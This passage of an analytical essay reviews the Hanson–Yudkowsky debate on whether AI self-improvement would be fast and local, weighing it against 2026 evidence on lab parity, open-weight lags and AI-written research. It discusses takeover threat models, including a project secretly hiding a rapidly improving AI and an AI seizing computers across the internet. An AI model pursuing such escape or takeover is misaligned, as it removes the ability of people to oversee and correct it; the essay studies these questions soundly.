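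Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's rule cannot choose between theories that fit the past equally well, but this also weakens Yudkowsky's own forecast. If history cannot settle which theory is right, theories in which an AI improves slowly or its rivals keep up remain possible. That is a reason to be very unsure, which is hard to reconcile with calling a fast, local takeoff likely. Hanson has not changed his mind on this point. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested theories.

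### A foom that takes two years

Yudkowsky finally took a side on Hanson's question about architecture and content in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions published on 11 December. He wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His model example was the Bayes net, a diagram of what influences what, which a program can use to reason about causes and probabilities. He admitted that he had not yet said much on the blog to support this view, which was the one Hanson most wanted him to argue for.

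Yudkowsky also said that his core argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he still meant a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of."

This made the improvement much slower. An order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, so Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude are about 66 doublings, slightly more than the sixty he gave. To improve that much in a week, an AI would have to double every two and a half hours. If it instead improves by six orders of magnitude over two years, it doubles about twenty times, or once every 37 days, which is close to the monthly doubling at the slow end of Hanson's own forecast for the economy.

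The comparison is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky never combined the six orders of magnitude with the two years, and he and Hanson were measuring different things. But it shows why they kept returning to locality. A project could grow more slowly than the economy Hanson expected and still count as a foom, as long as the rest of the world was not growing with it.

Secrecy matters much more in the slower version. At one doubling every 37 days, the AI would be about a thousand times more capable after a year, with as much growth still to come. Readers discussing the post disagreed about whether anyone could hide this. One asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Others pointed out that Apple, Google and hedge funds keep secrets, and one thought the public would dismiss a whistleblower as a crackpot. But a company can hide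 its source code without hiding its products, whereas an AI that took over computers across the internet, as Yudkowsky had imagined, would be hard to keep secret for long.

### The 2011 debate and the 2013 report

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality again at Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, those who first set off an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world." Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. According to Hanson's account, *Debating Yudkowsky* on Overcoming Bias, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought this showed little about him, since people with unusual views tend to gain votes in such debates. His own vote had fallen by seven, though, and Yudkowsky's by thirteen. A commenter on *Hanson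 Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* noted that, on the recording, the missing votes are attributed to more people being undecided.

Hanson now defined the main issue as the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. He left out the speed of computers and the ease of changing code, because every AI team would have both. He listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights.

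| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Able people may have children together, skills may support one another, or brains may differ in some chemical resource |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in everyday choices |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans had language, free hands and a culture that accumulated insights |
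| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Neither can people with low IQs, and nothing suggests that they lack a special architecture |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and no change to brains |
| Researchers working on general AI focus on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers gather small insights |

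Hanson's reply about chimpanzees matters most for locality. He argued that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and then a great deal. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor work alongside them well enough to share the gains, so humans took nearly everything. This gave Hanson an example of an extremely local takeoff that needed no great leap in brain design. His forecast for AI depends on rival teams being able to copy the leader, as the neighbours of farmers and industrialists could.

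Hanson also gave reasons to think powerful architectural insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Lenat had concluded from his program EURISKO, which Yudkowsky admired, that the main obstacle was a lack of content. Hanson conceded that Lenat's later database, Cyc, still did not learn quickly. At the debate itself, he said that Yudkowsky might be right, though he considered the chance small, and that somebody ought to be working on that possibility.

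Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in the 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called for models of the returns on cognitive reinvestment that past observations could rule out. He also argued for reasoning from underlying causes instead of analogies with supposedly similar events, a question of method on which he and Hanson had long disagreed. The scenario closest to Hanson's view is the one the report calls combustion, in which no single AI would matter much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so most progress in AI would still come from outside any one system.

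The report is a better argument than the posts Hanson had complained about, because it turns a vague dispute about recursion into one that evidence could in principle settle. It still lacks the evidence Hanson had asked for, that one project could find a long run of powerful insights before others copied them. High returns would make an AI improve quickly, but they could lead to explosive growth in either one AI or "a global population of AIs", and Yudkowsky himself asked which it might be. He discussed local and distributed explosions in the report, but described the arguments in that part as informal and left the size of the returns for others to work out.

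## What later AI progress says about the disagreements

When Yudkowsky's report came out in 2013, no company sold an AI that could program, write essays and prove theorems. By late 2026 several did, and their record is evidence about much of what he and Hanson had debated. Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be fastest once an AI did all of its own research, which has not happened yet.

### Whether one project pulls ahead

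Yudkowsky expected one project to end up far beyond everyone else, while Hanson expected rivals to stay close behind the leader. So far the leaders have been close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 six weeks after that model came out. In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models topped the index, and Epoch AI rated them roughly level. The lead also varies by subject. GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,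 but not on software engineering*).

The followers are not far behind either. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained weights (the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned) anyone may download and run (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures each model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon Ergo in 2026. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap is wider in some fields, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

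Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lets us convert such a lag into a difference in ability. It uses data from METR, a group that rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete with 50% success. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models trail by about 4.4 months, so the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. That lead is commercially useful but far smaller than the one a foom would produce.

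All these figures describe models that the public can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though these do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The fact that two companies have such models counts against a single runaway project. But some employees want future frontier models kept for internal use only. A company that did this would start to look like Hanson's UberTool, even if its motive was safety, and outsiders would have no good way to measure its lead.

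### Insights, data and computing power

Yudkowsky thought AI would advance mainly through a few deep insights. In 2011 he guessed about ten would be enough, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge, many small improvements and cheaper hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, reviewed the collected debate and compared how much the next fifteen years would have surprised each man's readers. It gave Hanson a slightly better record overall.

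Hanson was most clearly right about hardware. He had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes the years from 2012 to 2020 well. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The boom in neural networks began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program. According to the essay, the most important thing about AlexNet was that its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months.

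Yudkowsky later answered that the field needed so much computing power because of its researchers' limits, not because computer science required it. Nobody can rule this out, since it depends on what better researchers would have built. But this view would not have warned a reader in 2008 of what was about to happen.

More recent evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even so, at one operation per step, the two-billion-step-a-second processor in Yudkowsky's 2008 example would need about 1.6 billion years to perform 10²⁶ operations. His desktop estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one, but the training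 has to come first. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Kaplan's remarks also leave open whether the better algorithms came from a few large insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, and the 2023 essay took this as typical of the field. If that is still true, Yudkowsky was partly right about the importance of algorithms but wrong to expect a few large insights. The number of insights matters more for locality, because a project can keep one large insight to itself much more easily than stay ahead on hundreds of small ones.

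The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky thought this supported his view that people's accumulated skills offer little protection against rapid gains by an AI. Hanson called it very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, needed human games to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large part of what people have written.

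The 2023 essay would not declare a winner on this point, partly because its author did not know whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for general intelligence. Language models have led since then, which favours Hanson. But Mills reports that much of their recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, although language models start from human knowledge.

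Hanson did badly on two other forecasts. He thought emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, but emulations look as distant now as they did in 2008. He also had hopes for Lenat's database Cyc, which Yudkowsky had dismissed as mostly bogus. Modern language models surpass Cyc at almost everything and use none of its contents.

Both men underestimated how much a simple network could learn to do. Yudkowsky later acknowledged this to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, saying that systems such as GPT-3 had simpler architectures and "generalized more than I was arguing to Robin". He still thought this favoured his side, because Hanson had expected developers to train AIs separately for many specific fields. Yudkowsky remembered arguing in the debate that people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it, but the essay's author searched for that argument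 and could not find it. General-purpose models support Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that an AI able to do one demanding human job could learn many others, but he had not said that such an AI would be simple.

### What AIs can share

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have great difficulty using what other AIs had learned, while Hanson expected their designs to converge, which would make sharing easier. The 2023 essay found Hanson "the clear winner". Nearly all leading systems are now neural networks, and most use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help programs that handle speech, images or text. Developers also take what one network has learned about language or images and build it into others, and they can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. By 2011, Yudkowsky had softened his position a little, noting that chess programs had gained from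 shared techniques.

Some readers of the essay disputed this verdict. One thought that averaging weights worked only for image generators of this kind, and that two language models could share what they knew only by training on each other's outputs. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Both objections fit Yudkowsky's original claim that AIs would not easily exchange concepts directly. For the question of locality, though, sharing between people is enough, because a rival laboratory does not need its AI to understand the leader's AI if its engineers can copy the leader's methods.

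Published weights make translation unnecessary, because anyone can copy the whole network and everything it has learned. They are less useful for building the next network. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully explained how its training data was put together.

A developer can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This works even if the two models have nothing in common internally, so Yudkowsky's private languages are no obstacle. But the weaker model can learn only what the answers reveal, and its developer needs access to the stronger model. If a company kept its best model to itself, rivals could use neither its weights nor its answers. They would have to rely on published research, hire people who knew the methods or make the same discoveries themselves.

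### AI research done by AI

Yudkowsky expected AI to improve AI in a feedback loop until progress became extremely fast. Hanson thought that other factors would limit this loop and that many developers would share any gains from it.

AI already does a good deal of the work of developing AI. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is rough because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

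Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, which deserves more weight because it gives measurements.

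AI can do a large share of research and speed it up only a little, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would take 74% as long as before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This assumes that the shares measure time and that the tasks are done one after another. Writing code is only one part of research, so a company whose code is 90% AI-written may be far from a tenfold speedup. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Engelbart's tools.

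Epoch AI's tests suggest which parts of AI research still need people. Its researchers gave six leading models eleven tasks from their own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the models did best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. An AI would need these skills to do AI research unaided. Hong later found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to meet the standard for employees on a similar test. However, the models in the earlier test had only one attempt at each task and no human help, and the companies' unreleased models may do better.

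Nobody has yet measured whether the loop would overcome diminishing returns once AI did all the research. In the growth models discussed earlier, the answer depends on whether returns are above a threshold, and experts disagree about that. Patel (2026) interviewed two of them in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%.

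Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether better software would be enough by itself if the supply of computers and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Better AIs would use the same computers more efficiently to make still better AIs, and the process might continue through many orders of magnitude before it fizzled out. Erdil's rough example was ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to make this likely, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He also expects weaknesses of current models, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

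### Near parity and the outcomes Yudkowsky ruled out

A small lead could become a very large one if progress sped up, so the closeness of today's laboratories does not refute Yudkowsky. Open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which at today's pace means the leader can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21. If it doubled every week, the ratio would be about half a million.

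The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the lag is fixed. Followers would have their own AI researchers and might copy the leader's discoveries in days instead of months. If the lag shrank in step with the doubling time, the ratio would stay at 1.74 however fast everyone progressed. Hanson's forecast implies that the lag would shrink roughly like this, and Yudkowsky's implies that it would not. The record since 2024 does not show which forecast is right, because people were still doing much of the research and growth was far slower than either man had in mind.

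The record counts against Yudkowsky on how AI would get this far. He thought smooth progress up to average human ability was less likely than his other scenarios, and he did not expect such progress to continue past the level of a very smart person unless the AI was improving itself. The leading models reached their present abilities through a series of versions, with human researchers in charge throughout, and in some fields they are now well beyond very smart people. Mills describes how an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than 150 years.

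Something close to the outcome he ruled out has happened in mathematics. He could reply that AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so these systems no longer fit his description of an AI that does little to modify itself. He could add that a system that proves famous theorems but cannot design a good experiment has not really passed the human level. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would have helped anyone in 2008 foresee a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before a takeoff.

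### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand now

Hanson still expects slow progress in AI followed by very fast economic growth. When he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2024, he said it could take a hundred years to reach human-level AI, judging by how quickly machines were taking over people's jobs. But he still expected something to eventually cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to about two months. He argues that growth depends on finding innovations and even more on spreading them, which makes it hard for a small part of the world to outgrow the rest.

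Shapira objected that a discovery could spread through a single large AI almost instantly. This would matter greatly if one AI already did most of the world's research, but it does not explain how that AI got so far ahead of its rivals. Hanson's timescale is harder to defend, because even Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. AI has, however, progressed faster at proving theorems than at replacing workers, and its failures on Epoch AI's tasks help explain why.

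Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about the outcome of AI development. The 2023 essay put his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe above 99% and Hanson's below 1%, though its author added that the two men may mean different things by "catastrophe". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

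This argument is about what such an AI would do once it existed, so it does not depend on a local foom. It would apply equally to an AI that took ten years to build and had five close rivals. The near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence for Hanson's view of competition so far, but it is weak evidence about whether people would be safe.

That depends much more on what AIs will want and whether people can control them, which the 2008 debate treated mostly as a side issue. Patel describes this as another important crux of the conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they far outnumbered and outthought, and about how much it matters that today's AIs are mostly "pretty nice".
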